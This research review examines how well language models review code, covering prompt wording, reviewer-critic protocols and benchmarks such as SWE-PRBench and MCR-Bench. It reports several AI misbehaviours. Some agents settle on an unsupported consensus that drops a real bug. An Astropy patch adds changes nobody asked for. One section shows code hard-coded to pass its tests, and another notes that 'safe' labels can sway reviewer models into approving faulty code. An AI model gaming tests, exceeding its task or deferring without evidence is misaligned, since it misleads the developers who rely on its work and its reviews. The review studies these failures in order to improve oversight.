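A flag on a fixed file can be correct, because the file may contain another fault. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 such flags raised under neutral wording and judged 75% of them false. For Opus 4.5, though, more than half of the flags pointed to a real bug unrelated to the recorded one. Under the same wording, 46% of Opus 4.5's flags on vulnerable files and 71% of Haiku's were right only by accident, because they described a different problem from the recorded vulnerability.

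Reassuring the reviewer had a much larger effect than making it suspicious. When the prompt asserted that specific types of vulnerability were absent, GPT-4o-mini flagged only 3.6% of vulnerable files and 2.0% of fixed ones. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) covers code smells, signs of poor design such as overlong functions. Changing only the wording of the prompt flipped 40% to 72% of the models' decisions, and claiming that the code had already passed static analysis suppressed nearly all detection. Before making a prompt more hostile, a team might do better to delete any assurance that the code is sound.

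### A reviewer with a critic

The most detailed study with "adversarial" in its name leaves the reviewer's tone alone. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a protocol (unrelated to BMad Method's page of the same title) in which a critic attacks the review. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protocol works like this:

1. The writer produces a version of the code, and nobody may edit it during the review.
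2. The reviewer reads the code with the original request, reports any bugs and either approves the code or asks for changes.
3. The critic, a fresh agent, receives the same material plus the review. It checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any, then agrees or disagrees. If it disagrees, the reviewer answers with a revised review, and the exchange continues for up to five rounds.
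4. Once the two agree on a review, the writer edits the code and the new version goes back to step 2.

The process stops only if the reviewer finds no flaw in its first review and the critic agrees immediately. If they argue at all, the code gets another round of editing and review, even when the argument ends in approval.

The prompt gives the reviewer the role of a senior software engineer, with instructions to look for bugs, edge cases and logic errors, ignore style, and cite lines or snippets. It does not include an instruction to assume that the code is wrong. The methods with one and two ordinary reviewers used the same prompt, so the study compares ways of organising a review and provides little evidence about the effect of hostile wording.

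Qiu and Gill first tried the protocol on 105 competition-style programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, scored by hidden tests. Of these tasks, 57 are labeled "hard".

| Method | All 105 tasks solved | Hard tasks solved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| Writer criticises its own code | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 |
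| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 |

MARS is an earlier method with five agents: a writer, three reviewers that do not see each other's work, and a fifth that combines their reviews. In the paper's text, its results are 85% and 43 hard tasks, which contradicts the table. The same passage puts MARS 5 percentage points above the simpler methods and 3 hard tasks above the single reviewer. Both differences match the table, so the table's figures are probably right.

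Adding one ordinary reviewer did not change the overall score. Adding the critic as well raised it from 77% to 87%, or about ten more tasks, but the two together solved only about five more tasks than MARS. Even if they solved every task that MARS did plus five more, the lead could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, all five tasks on which they differed would favor the same one 1 time in 16.

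The result on the ten tasks may not be due entirely to the critic either. With one or two reviewers, the writer revised its code only once, whereas the new protocol allowed repeated revisions. Qiu and Gill did not give the single reviewer as many rounds, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the critic from that of the extra revisions.

### When the agents agree too easily

Qiu and Gill then tested the reviewer and critic without a writer on the 100 pull requests of SWE-PRBench, which scores a model's comments by how well they match those of human reviewers. The reviewer and critic had the lowest F1, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.503 for two reviewers and 0.501 for MARS.

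Two cases show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative bug. Another step then split the review into five comments, and the model that scored them marked three as fabricated. F1 for that pull request was 0.250.

In the other case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a problem that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident general argument that cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. The F1 score was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for MARS, which caught the bug.

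Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*, meaning that the agents agree without enough evidence. Anyone reading only the final review would mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

To remedy this, they changed how the agents disagree. The critic now had to agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern it could not back with code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise or drop the finding. If the critic raised only a concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

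This is the best evidence for demanding proof, but it tests a narrower change than telling the reviewer to cite its evidence. The reviewer's original prompt already asked for file names, lines or snippets, and it still produced weak findings. The new prompts required the agents to include code when they argued with each other. They also told the reviewer to keep all its findings when the critic agreed, and to add any bug the critic had found. Any of these instructions could have raised the score. The paper also reports F1 without precision or recall, so we can't tell whether the agents found more real problems or made fewer false claims.

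Qiu and Gill drew the two cases from the benchmark, then scored both versions of the prompts on all 100 of its pull requests. They don't mention a held-out test set. However, those two cases can't explain the whole gain. If F1 is an average over pull requests, perfect scores on both would add about 0.015, but overall F1 rose by 0.076. The more likely risk is that the revised rules suit this benchmark and its scoring model better than they would another team's code.

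### Attacking a finding instead of the code

Agents can agree on a wrong conclusion even when told to disagree. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one person's 31-day search for security faults and defects in technical standards. Adversarial agents tried to disprove each of roughly 171 candidate findings. These agents and later checks rejected about 79% of them.

Early on, more than 80 agents working on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, endorsed a claim that it had a flaw. The flaw would have let an attacker recover a message by sending altered copies and watching how the program responded. Ten agents assigned to check the claim, including a more senior model, all confirmed it.

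They had assumed that an altered message with valid padding would yield the real key. It actually yields a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the attacker sees the same response either way. A separate agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL, ran a few cases and showed that the flaw did not exist. Agarwal concluded that adversarial framing was not enough and required a practical test wherever one was possible.

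The agents also unanimously rejected a real fault, an overflow in a colour-management library. They argued that an attacker would need to supply at least 174 MB of data. Another agent, assigned to search the possible dimensions, found a 4.8 KB input that triggered the overflow, which is now a recorded vulnerability.

Agarwal did not measure recall or test the method with parts removed, so we can't tell from the campaign how much the instruction to refute contributed. The campaign does suggest that agreement among many agents is weak evidence when they share the same assumption. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) recalls a similar outcome in his own small pilot, where later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them.

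### The protocol on real repositories

Qiu and Gill also ran their protocol on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues in Python projects. Claude Code had to fix each issue, and hidden tests scored the result. It fixed 71.6% without review, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with the reviewer and critic. With the reviewer and critic, it fixed 18 more issues than without review, but the process used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

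These runs used the original prompts, so they do not test the evidence rules that helped on SWE-PRBench. The protocol also made the agent write a plan and have it reviewed before editing the code. The version without review had no such step, so some of the 18 extra fixes may have come from planning.

One bug that the new protocol fixed was in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart erased settings that hid some of its labels. Without review, and with MARS, the agent restored the labels' visibility after the settings had been erased, and both patches failed. The new protocol's reviewer initially made the same mistake, but the critic spotted it, and the agent changed the code that clears the chart so that it kept the settings. That patch was about 20 lines long, less than half the length of the others.

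The opposite happened in Astropy, an astronomy library. The issue asked for one new option when writing a table, and without review the agent added it correctly in 24 lines. Under the protocol, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table separately. The critic let the question through, and the agent added a reading function and removed an existing setting. The patch then failed the tests. Neither the reviewer nor the critic had pointed out that the issue didn't ask for these changes. Requiring them to cite code might not have stopped them, since the code in question existed, so they needed to cite the requirement.

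### Asking about one failure

The largest difference between two wordings comes from a blog post, Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*. In March 2026 its author had five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) write code for ten common tasks and then review their own work in the same session. In an open review, the models named the serious production fault the author had in mind 13% of the time. When the author asked about the relevant conditions, they explained the fault every time. The post describes more than 3,000 trials, and its method note gives over 3,700.

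One task was a function that retries a failed request to another service. The models made it wait one second, then two, then four. If a thousand clients fail at about the same time, they retry in waves and can overload the service again. Adding a random delay prevents this. An open review mentioned the problem in 4% to 63% of trials, depending on the model. The models described the waves and recommended the random delay when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once.

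The models were even less likely to mention faults unprompted when those faults depended on how the program would be run. One scheduler worked as a single copy but ran every job twice when two copies ran side by side. Four of the five models never mentioned this in an open review, and the fifth did so in 8% of trials. In another task, a model praised its code for reading a database table row by row, although the code loaded the whole table into memory. When asked about 500 million rows, the model calculated that the code would need 500 GB and said the program would crash.

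The models plainly knew about these faults, so an open review can miss a problem that the model can explain. But the comparison favors the targeted question, because asking about 1,000 simultaneous clients gives away most of the answer. It does not show that a general "what could break?" would work as well. The author also reports no trials that asked the same question about code that already handled the problem, so we can't tell whether the models would have invented a fault there.

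The post also doesn't explain what counted as naming the fault, though the author says the prompts, responses and scoring scripts are on GitHub. The models reviewed the code in the session where it was written, so a fresh session might give different rates. The faults were failures under heavy use, which count as mismatches only if the specification says how many clients or rows to expect. The author reports that the models caught ordinary errors in the code, such as wrong logic, fairly reliably without a hint.

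*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) provides the missing check for false alarms, at least for narrow questions. It tested six prompt designs for finding more examples of a known kind of bug. When the prompt stated the security rule the code should follow, 92.2% of the faults Llama 4 reported were real. Given pairs of code snippets, the model also judged both correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with about 25% for random yes-or-no answers. Showing it an earlier fix for the same kind of bug gave only moderate accuracy and cost more.

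Naming a type of fault does not always help, though. The strongest prompt used by Alexopoulos and colleagues also named the type of vulnerability, but it helped little with models that already flagged nearly everything. A rule for what safe code must do, or a question about a particular situation, gives the reviewer more to check than the name of a fault type does.

### Which wording has support

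The case for targeted questions is the strongest of the three, provided that the team checks how often they produce false alarms. The evidence for demanding proof is thinner, but the demand is easy to add and makes findings easier to check. No comparable evidence supports a hostile tone. The best-controlled improvement to a prompt is the change of order that Mahmud tested, which puts the explanation before the verdict and is unrelated to attacking the code.

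One objection to targeted questions, raised in the blog post, is that a developer who knows to ask about 1,000 clients would probably have spotted the missing delay already. This is a problem for faults that the specification doesn't cover. It matters less for mismatches between the code and the specification, because most of the questions come from the specification. A shop owner with no knowledge of the code could ask what an order of exactly 100 costs and which line logs the discount. The owner could catch the rounding by asking which requirement justifies each step of the calculation.

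## What do reviewers overlook in real code changes, and what misleads them?

A pull request in a working project is harder to review than a short function. The change may span several files, and its requirements may be split among an issue, the pull request's description and team conventions that nobody wrote down.

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models real pull requests and counted how many of the human reviewers' points each model also raised. The best model raised 31% of them and the worst 21%. The prompt was ordinary, so these results apply to model review in general and don't test the adversarial instruction.

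### How the benchmark scores a review

Kumar began with about 3,000 merged pull requests from active open-source projects, then filtered out those that changed only documentation, had fewer than two substantive human comments, or had more than 30% of their comments written by AI tools. From the remaining 700, Kumar kept the 350 with the strongest signs of a thorough review, such as many comments and long discussions. The human reviewers' comments serve as the answer key.

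The models reviewed a sample of 100. Their instructions were to report four to six issues, each traceable to a specific line, and not to invent behaviour the code didn't show.

GPT-5.2 then compared every finding with the human comments. A finding counted as *confirmed* if a human reviewer had raised the same underlying issue and called for the same kind of change. It counted as *plausible* if it was correct but no human reviewer had raised it, and as *fabricated* if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't there. Each finding could match only one comment. A blind check of 30 of these labels found 25 correct.

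| Model | Human points found, diff only (%) | Findings fabricated, average (%) | Score, diff only | Score, with surrounding code | Score, with tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6 | 34.6 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5 | 35.3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7 | 22.7 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
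| Mistral Small | 25.7 | 25.1 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3 | 41.7 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 19.3 | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 35.3 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

The paper's abstract puts the lowest detection rate at 15%, but its table of results starts at 21%.

The rates are low partly because the models often saw only part of the change. The prompt had room for 800 to 1,200 tokens of changed code from at most four files, while the median pull request in the collection changes six files and adds 158 lines. The request for four to six issues also limits recall on any pull request where human reviewers raised ten.

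Results also depend on the review set-up. Qiu and Gill's single reviewer had an F1 of 0.495 on the same benchmark, so its recall must have been at least 33%, even if its precision was perfect.

### More context, lower scores

Each model reviewed the pull requests with three amounts of context. The smallest contained the changed lines, a short summary of the change and a few details such as its title. The middle one added surrounding code, and the largest also added outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower with the largest than with the smallest, though the two Mistral models scored slightly higher with the largest than with the middle one.

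Recall has the largest weight in the score, but precision and usefulness also raise it, and fabricated or repeated findings lower it. A model's score could therefore fall because the model found fewer real problems or because it fabricated more findings.

Kumar attributes the drop to attention, arguing that the models can't reliably tell changed lines from unchanged ones when the prompt contains both. Length is an unlikely cause, because the prompt grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. But the code added to the prompt from the changed files was the version before the change, and a reviewer could easily confuse an old function with the new lines next to it.

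Kumar advises teams to supply the diff alone. That advice may be right for a reviewer that receives a fixed extract chosen by a script, but it's weak evidence about a reviewer that can open files and search the repository. In Anthropic's sample review, the insurer's website had a fault that nobody could have seen in the diff.

The benchmark also sorts pull requests by where the evidence for an issue is. Given only the diff, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.18 when the evidence was in the changed lines, 0.22 when it was elsewhere in the same file and 0.17 when it was in another file. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.21, 0.20 and 0.12 in the same three cases. Adding the surrounding code should have helped with issues whose evidence was elsewhere in the same file, but it cut both models' scores on them to 0.10.

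The sorting may be the problem here. It relies on whether the human reviewer commented on a changed line, and people often attach a comment to one line while thinking about another.

### Human comments as a stand-in for the specification

Suppose a human reviewer of the online shop's discount function asks for a clearer variable name and doesn't notice the rounding. If a model reports the rounding but not the variable name, its finding would be rated only "plausible", and its recall would be lower because it missed the reviewer's comment.

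Comments like the one about the name are common. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified points raised by human reviewers in a different collection of pull requests. About 65% concerned documentation, layout, code organisation or tests. The other 35% concerned what the program does, and some of those would have had no basis in a written specification.

An answer key made from reviewers' comments also lacks every fault those reviewers missed. Zheng and colleagues removed pull requests that were later found to have introduced a bug. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but it also removes cases where a second reviewer would have been most useful. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 papers and recommends that future benchmarks also build the code and run tests.

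Kumar's 31% measures agreement with human reviewers. A model could agree with them on few points and still find most mismatches with the specification, or agree on many and find few.

### Faults that persist over several rounds

Zheng and colleagues built the MCR-Bench benchmark to test whether a reviewer can track a fault as the code changes. It contains 2,269 pull requests in five languages. Each went through at least two rounds of comments and revisions, with an average of 3.8. A language model extracted the faults from the human discussion and marked each as new, open, resolved or reopened after every round. The researchers kept only pull requests on which three runs of the model agreed, and at least two developers then checked the result.

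Seven models reviewed the changes. They received the description, any linked issue, the current diff and the discussion so far. The prompt therefore already included the human reviewer's comment on any fault left over from an earlier round.

Even so, the models missed many faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall, at 63.0%, with a precision of 57.9%. GPT-5.2 found 56.1% with a precision of 62.2%, and Qwen3 Max found only 34.1%. These recall figures aren't comparable with Kumar's because Kumar's models had no discussion to read.

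Most models did worse as the rounds went on. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.53 in the fifth and 0.29 in the tenth. GPT-5.2's fell less, from 0.60 at the start to 0.57 in the fifth round and 0.50 in the tenth. Scores for the last rounds are unreliable, however, because 85% of the pull requests had only three to five rounds.

Four programmers sorted the missed faults by cause:

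- In 25.1% of cases, the model stopped mentioning a fault from an earlier round before anyone had fixed it.
- In 23.4%, it didn't follow the effects of a change into other files.
- In 22.3%, finding the fault required reasoning about the meaning of the code or the specification.
- In 15.2%, it took a partial fix for a complete one.
- In 6.5%, it believed a developer's claim without checking the code.

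Other causes account for the remaining 7.5%. Forgetting was the most common cause. A natural remedy would be a numbered list of findings, each kept open until somebody answers it, as in the UT Austin protocol, but MCR-Bench doesn't test this.

Long reviews also produce their own false alarms. In the largest group, 32.5%, the model misidentified which version of the code a comment referred to and reported a fault as new after the developer had fixed it.

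A ready-made review tool didn't solve these problems. Zheng and colleagues adapted PR-Agent, an open-source tool that runs a model through a review workflow, and compared it with asking the same models directly. Inside the tool, GPT-5.2's recall fell from 56.1% to 34.0%, although its comments scored as much more informative (0.93 against 0.36). Only Qwen3 Max's F1 improved, and only by 0.01. The tool was designed for a single round, so this is a hard test for it.

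### Results by kind of mismatch

Neither benchmark divides faults into omissions, contradictions and unrequested behaviour. MCR-Bench uses categories from earlier research on code review, and a few of them come close. The table gives the average recall of the seven models for some of these categories:

| Category | What it covers | Share of all faults (%) | Average recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Missing guards for errors and unhandled states | 4.8 | 55.8 |
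| Resource | Handling of variables, resources and state | 3.6 | 50.0 |
| Logic | Algorithms, business rules and control flow | 13.4 | 49.9 |
| Interface | Agreements between components | 5.2 | 44.6 |
| Security and privacy | Security holes and exposure of private data | 0.6 | 41.9 |
| Test | Tests to add or improve | 9.0 | 40.9 |
| Support | Use of outside systems and libraries | 3.2 | 40.7 |
| Performance | Speed and efficiency | 3.7 | 40.5 |
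| Organisation | Code to move, split or merge | 9.6 | 39.1 |

Missing checks are omissions, and the models found them more often than anything else. But a missing check leaves a visible gap next to the line that needs it, which the shop's missing log does not. The 55.8% may therefore overstate how often reviewers notice that no code fulfils a requirement.

Most contradictions between code and specification would fall under the logic category, as the shop's wrong threshold does, because the code misapplies a business rule. The seven models found about half of the logic faults, from 41.6% for Kimi K2 to 65.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That is far below the results on short functions, where the better models rejected nearly all faulty code. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since reviewers of short functions only had to reject faulty code, while MCR-Bench requires them to identify the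 particular fault. The logic category also includes code that is wrong on general grounds as well as code that contradicts a written requirement.

Neither benchmark has a category for unrequested behaviour, and the answer key includes it only if a human reviewer objected to it. The earlier evidence isn't encouraging. Models often misnamed the fault when a program contained an extra step, and Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic let an unrequested function into Astropy.

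There are two partial measurements for rules that span several files. Kumar's models scored between 0.10 and 0.17 on such pull requests with the diff alone, in the three cases where the paper breaks down the scores. The fuller context hardly changed this, but it included at most a few hundred tokens from related files. In MCR-Bench, failure to follow a change into other files accounts for nearly a quarter of missed faults. We can't calculate a miss rate from that share without also knowing how many cross-file faults the models found.

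If a requirement isn't written down, a reviewer has nothing to compare the code with. Human reviewers enforce many such rules from memory, and both benchmarks penalize models that don't guess them. Unwritten requirements also cause false alarms. Zheng and colleagues attribute 22.4% of these to ignorance of a project's conventions or field, and another 12.1% to advice that ignored which language versions the project had to support. Writing such rules into the specification lets the reviewer check them, whereas asking it to infer them encourages it to invent requirements, as described earlier.

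In MCR-Bench, models found serious faults somewhat more often than trivial ones. Average recall was 52.3% for critical faults, which cause crashes or data loss, and 40.5% for trivial ones such as misspellings. On average, models still missed nearly half of the critical faults, though this figure is less certain because fewer than 1% of all faults were critical.

### A missing check behind an assertion

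One missed fault shows how code can look safer than it is. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that handles the attributes of a saved machine-learning model. The attribute names must be unique, and the function asserts that they are. But nothing checks the saved file beforehand, so a file with two identical names makes the assertion fail and crashes the program.

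GPT-5.2 judged this function safe, explaining that the function "uses pointers to stable elements". When told that a junior developer had written the code, it again found no obvious memory or command injection problems. It looked for familiar security holes and missed that the code assumes the names are unique.

GPT-5.2 changed its verdict to vulnerable when the prompt attributed the same code to a principal security engineer. The new verdict was right, but the model based it on a faulty pointer that didn't exist. In total, the model accepted nine vulnerable functions under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name, but rejected them under the engineer's. It identified the real fault in two of the nine, was partly right about two and was wrong about five. A developer who acted on those five explanations would have left the vulnerabilities in place.

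### Comments that misdescribe the code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how models' judgements of a program change when its comments or names change but its behaviour doesn't. They took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one faulty solution per problem, and removed all comments. Six models then judged whether each program solved its task.

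In one version, the program began with the comment "correct code". In another, two or three comments described the wrong task. These are the results for four of the models on the Python programs, in per cent:

| Model | Faulty accepted: no comment | Faulty accepted: "correct code" | Faulty accepted: wrong description | Correct rejected: no comment | Correct rejected: "correct code" | Correct rejected: wrong description |
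|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 49.0 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 | 48.2 | 23.5 | 20.3 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 | 34.7 | 14.5 | 35.8 | 17.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5 | 41.9 | 7.0 | 51.0 | 16.7 | 75.5 |

Adding a comment with two words of praise for the code led every model to accept more faulty programs, and Llama accepted two and a half times as many. The models also accepted more of the correct ones. The comment made them more lenient without making them worse at telling correct code from faulty code. GPT-4o's d', the measure introduced earlier, stayed at about 1.4, and Claude's went from 1.2 to 1.3. The prompt had the models reason step by step, so reasoning alone doesn't remove the effect.

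Comments that described a different task had the opposite effect. With them, GPT-4o rejected 39.5% of correct programs, up from 15.3%. A human reviewer would want those comments corrected, but the rejections were still wrong because the question was whether the program solved the problem.

A comment that matches the specification when the code doesn't would be more dangerous. If the shop's function had the comment "discount from 100 upwards" above the line that tests for more than 100, a reviewer might read the comment and not check the test itself. The wrong descriptions Moon and colleagues used departed from the task, so their results don't cover this case.

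The experiment on names was also limited to names that hide what a variable holds, not names that misstate it. Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with 24 random letters, which usually made the models more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, accepted 31.0% of faulty Python programs with random names and 19.3% with the original ones. A variable called `total_after_discount` that holds the total before the discount could mislead a reviewer in a different way.

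Adding one unused function to a program did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction, but adding eight raised the share of faulty Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53%. Agents that leave unused code behind may therefore make their own mistakes harder to catch.

All six models are now old, and comments may mislead newer ones less. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a test by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though the test used only 100 samples.

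### Descriptions that call the code safe

Newer models still respond to what the prompt says about the code. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, and changed only the text around the code. In one pair of prompts, an automated security analysis had supposedly marked the function either SAFE or VULNERABLE. The table shows how much more often each model flagged code under the VULNERABLE label, in percentage points:

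| Model | Vulnerable functions | Harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

Six models followed the label, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 went against it. Compared with a neutral prompt, the SAFE label lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall by 12 points. The milder statement that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks lowered recall by 2 points.

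The author's claimed seniority affected the commercial models less than the open ones. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek and the other open models flagged more code when it was attributed to a new junior developer than to a principal security engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no overall difference, but only because opposite effects cancelled out. It caught 12 vulnerabilities only under the junior developer's name and 15 only under the engineer's.

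Two prompts in this study differed in how adversarial they were. One asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and the other asked it to identify potential violations. Asking for violations raised recall by 16 points over the neutral prompt, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5. Across the eight models, the gap between the two wordings averaged 19.6 points on vulnerable functions and 18.3 on harmless ones. Asking for violations therefore found more real faults but also produced nearly as many extra false alarms.

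A reminder that recognising safe code prevents unnecessary delays had a larger effect, cutting recall by 25 points on average. A warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach changed recall by less than one point. On this evidence, a team that added the reminder about delays to its prompt to get quicker reviews would miss many more vulnerabilities.

Across all the wordings, the false-alarm rate rose by about one point for every point gained in recall. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how readily a model flags code, not how well it can tell vulnerable code from harmless code. But this result was almost inevitable, because half of the functions were vulnerable and the models' precision stayed between 49% and 55%, which is close to chance. A reviewer that can't tell vulnerable code from harmless code will flag more of both when it becomes more suspicious.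 The result may not hold for easier code.

Mismatches with a specification may be especially open to this influence. Results for faults that require reasoning about a program's state, such as a possible division by zero, shifted by an average of 16.8 points depending on the outcome of the supposed earlier analysis, compared with 10.5 points for faults with a recognisable pattern. Checking a business rule is closer to reasoning about state than to spotting a pattern, but the study contains no specifications, so it can't confirm this.

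These results bear on whether a reviewer should see the writer's own report. A verdict on the code, such as "safe" or "all checks passed", can sway the reviewer and gives it nothing to verify. But Kumar found that a short, model-written summary of the main changes reduced fabricated findings. A team could give the reviewer the writer's account of what changed, with any verdicts removed.

In MCR-Bench, only 6.5% of missed faults came from trusting a developer's claims, which suggests that such claims matter less in ordinary reviews than in an experiment designed around them. Someone who wants faulty code approved can also exploit a reviewer's trust in these claims. According to earlier work cited in *Trusting the Tool*, hiding unverifiable comments from the reviewer is a better defence than telling it to distrust them.

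### Code fitted to its tests

A writer that can see the tests may produce code that satisfies them and ignores the specification. The shop's suite tries orders of 50 and 150, and this function passes both:

```python
def amount_due(goods, gift_cards):
    if goods == 150:
        return 135
    return goods + gift_cards
```

This is easy to spot in a four-line function. In a large change, the special case may look like an ordinary exception, or the writer may have adjusted a general rule until the tests passed. The test result then misleads the reviewer in the same way as a false SAFE label, even though the code did pass.

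Shen and colleagues' study of Django patch reviews offers the closest comparison so far. All the patches had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but 55 failed a stricter set. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 accepted the patch in 59% of their reviews of these failing patches, although they could run code and write their own tests. That figure isn't a miss rate for test-fitted code, because a patch can pass a weak suite without having been fitted to it, and the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

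A reviewer is more likely to catch such code if it takes its inputs from the specification and avoids the values in the test suite. An order of 200 exposes the error in the function above, because the specification requires a price of 180 and the function charges 200.

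## Does a different model review better than the one that wrote the code?

If the model that wrote the online shop's discount function took "100 or more" to mean "above 100", it may misread the phrase again when it reviews the code and miss the error. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents, but acknowledges that the habit that led a model to write a vulnerability may also stop it from flagging one.

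A model can, however, recognise faults in code it has just written. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that an automated theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and flagged 70 of them. The prompt was specifically about security, and the set contained no safe programs, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. A model from another company may also misread the specification in the same way as the model that wrote the code, in which case switching reviewers would not help catch the error.

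### Three kinds of independence

A *fresh session* removes the writer's conversation but leaves the model's training the same, so a habitual misreading would survive.

A *different model* has had different training, although companies train on much of the same material.

*Withheld information* is anything that could sway the reviewer and is not shown to it. It may be the writer's claim that the code is safe, which is only an opinion, or the specification itself, which the reviewer needs to find mismatches.

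The model, the session and the background given to the reviewer often change together. A developer who pastes a diff into another company's chatbot switches models, starts a new session and probably leaves out most of the background. If the chatbot finds more faults, the developer can't tell which change helped.

### Do models favour their own code?

Models often pick their own answer when comparing it with another. This may be favouritism, but a model that got a question wrong is also likely to be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They had a judge compare its own inferior answer with a better one, then swapped in another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own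 answer as favouritism. After this correction, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons.

Some of the preference remained for code. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong programs with an average probability of 38.7%, 9 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong programs. Seven of the eleven models tested on code still had a statistically significant preference, of 1 to 10 points. Most models in this study are open models that newer releases have since replaced.

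Style explains part of models' apparent preference for their own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, at 63.4% and 64.2%. When only one program had documentation, Claude picked it 84% of the time. After normalising the code, the researchers found no significant self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) studied a situation closer to what happens after a review. It tested whether four models resisted a correct fix to their own draft more than a fresh model did, and found little or no extra resistance.

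Favouritism is therefore a weak reason to use a different model as the reviewer. A better reason is that even an impartial model can misread the specification the same way when it reviews the code as when it wrote it.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Knight and Leveson ran a human version of this test in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

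*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, 21 failed on at least one of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

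The most common mistake was in a requirement to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle encloses them. Agents from several companies made this error. Among pairs of failing programs from the same agent tool, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different tools. A reviewer that would make this error itself may well miss it in another agent's code.

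Mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems, then combined the programs in threes and took the majority output. When all three programs came from one model, voting achieved 27% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When they came from at least two models, it achieved 44%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The shop code's fault on an order of exactly 100 is of this kind.

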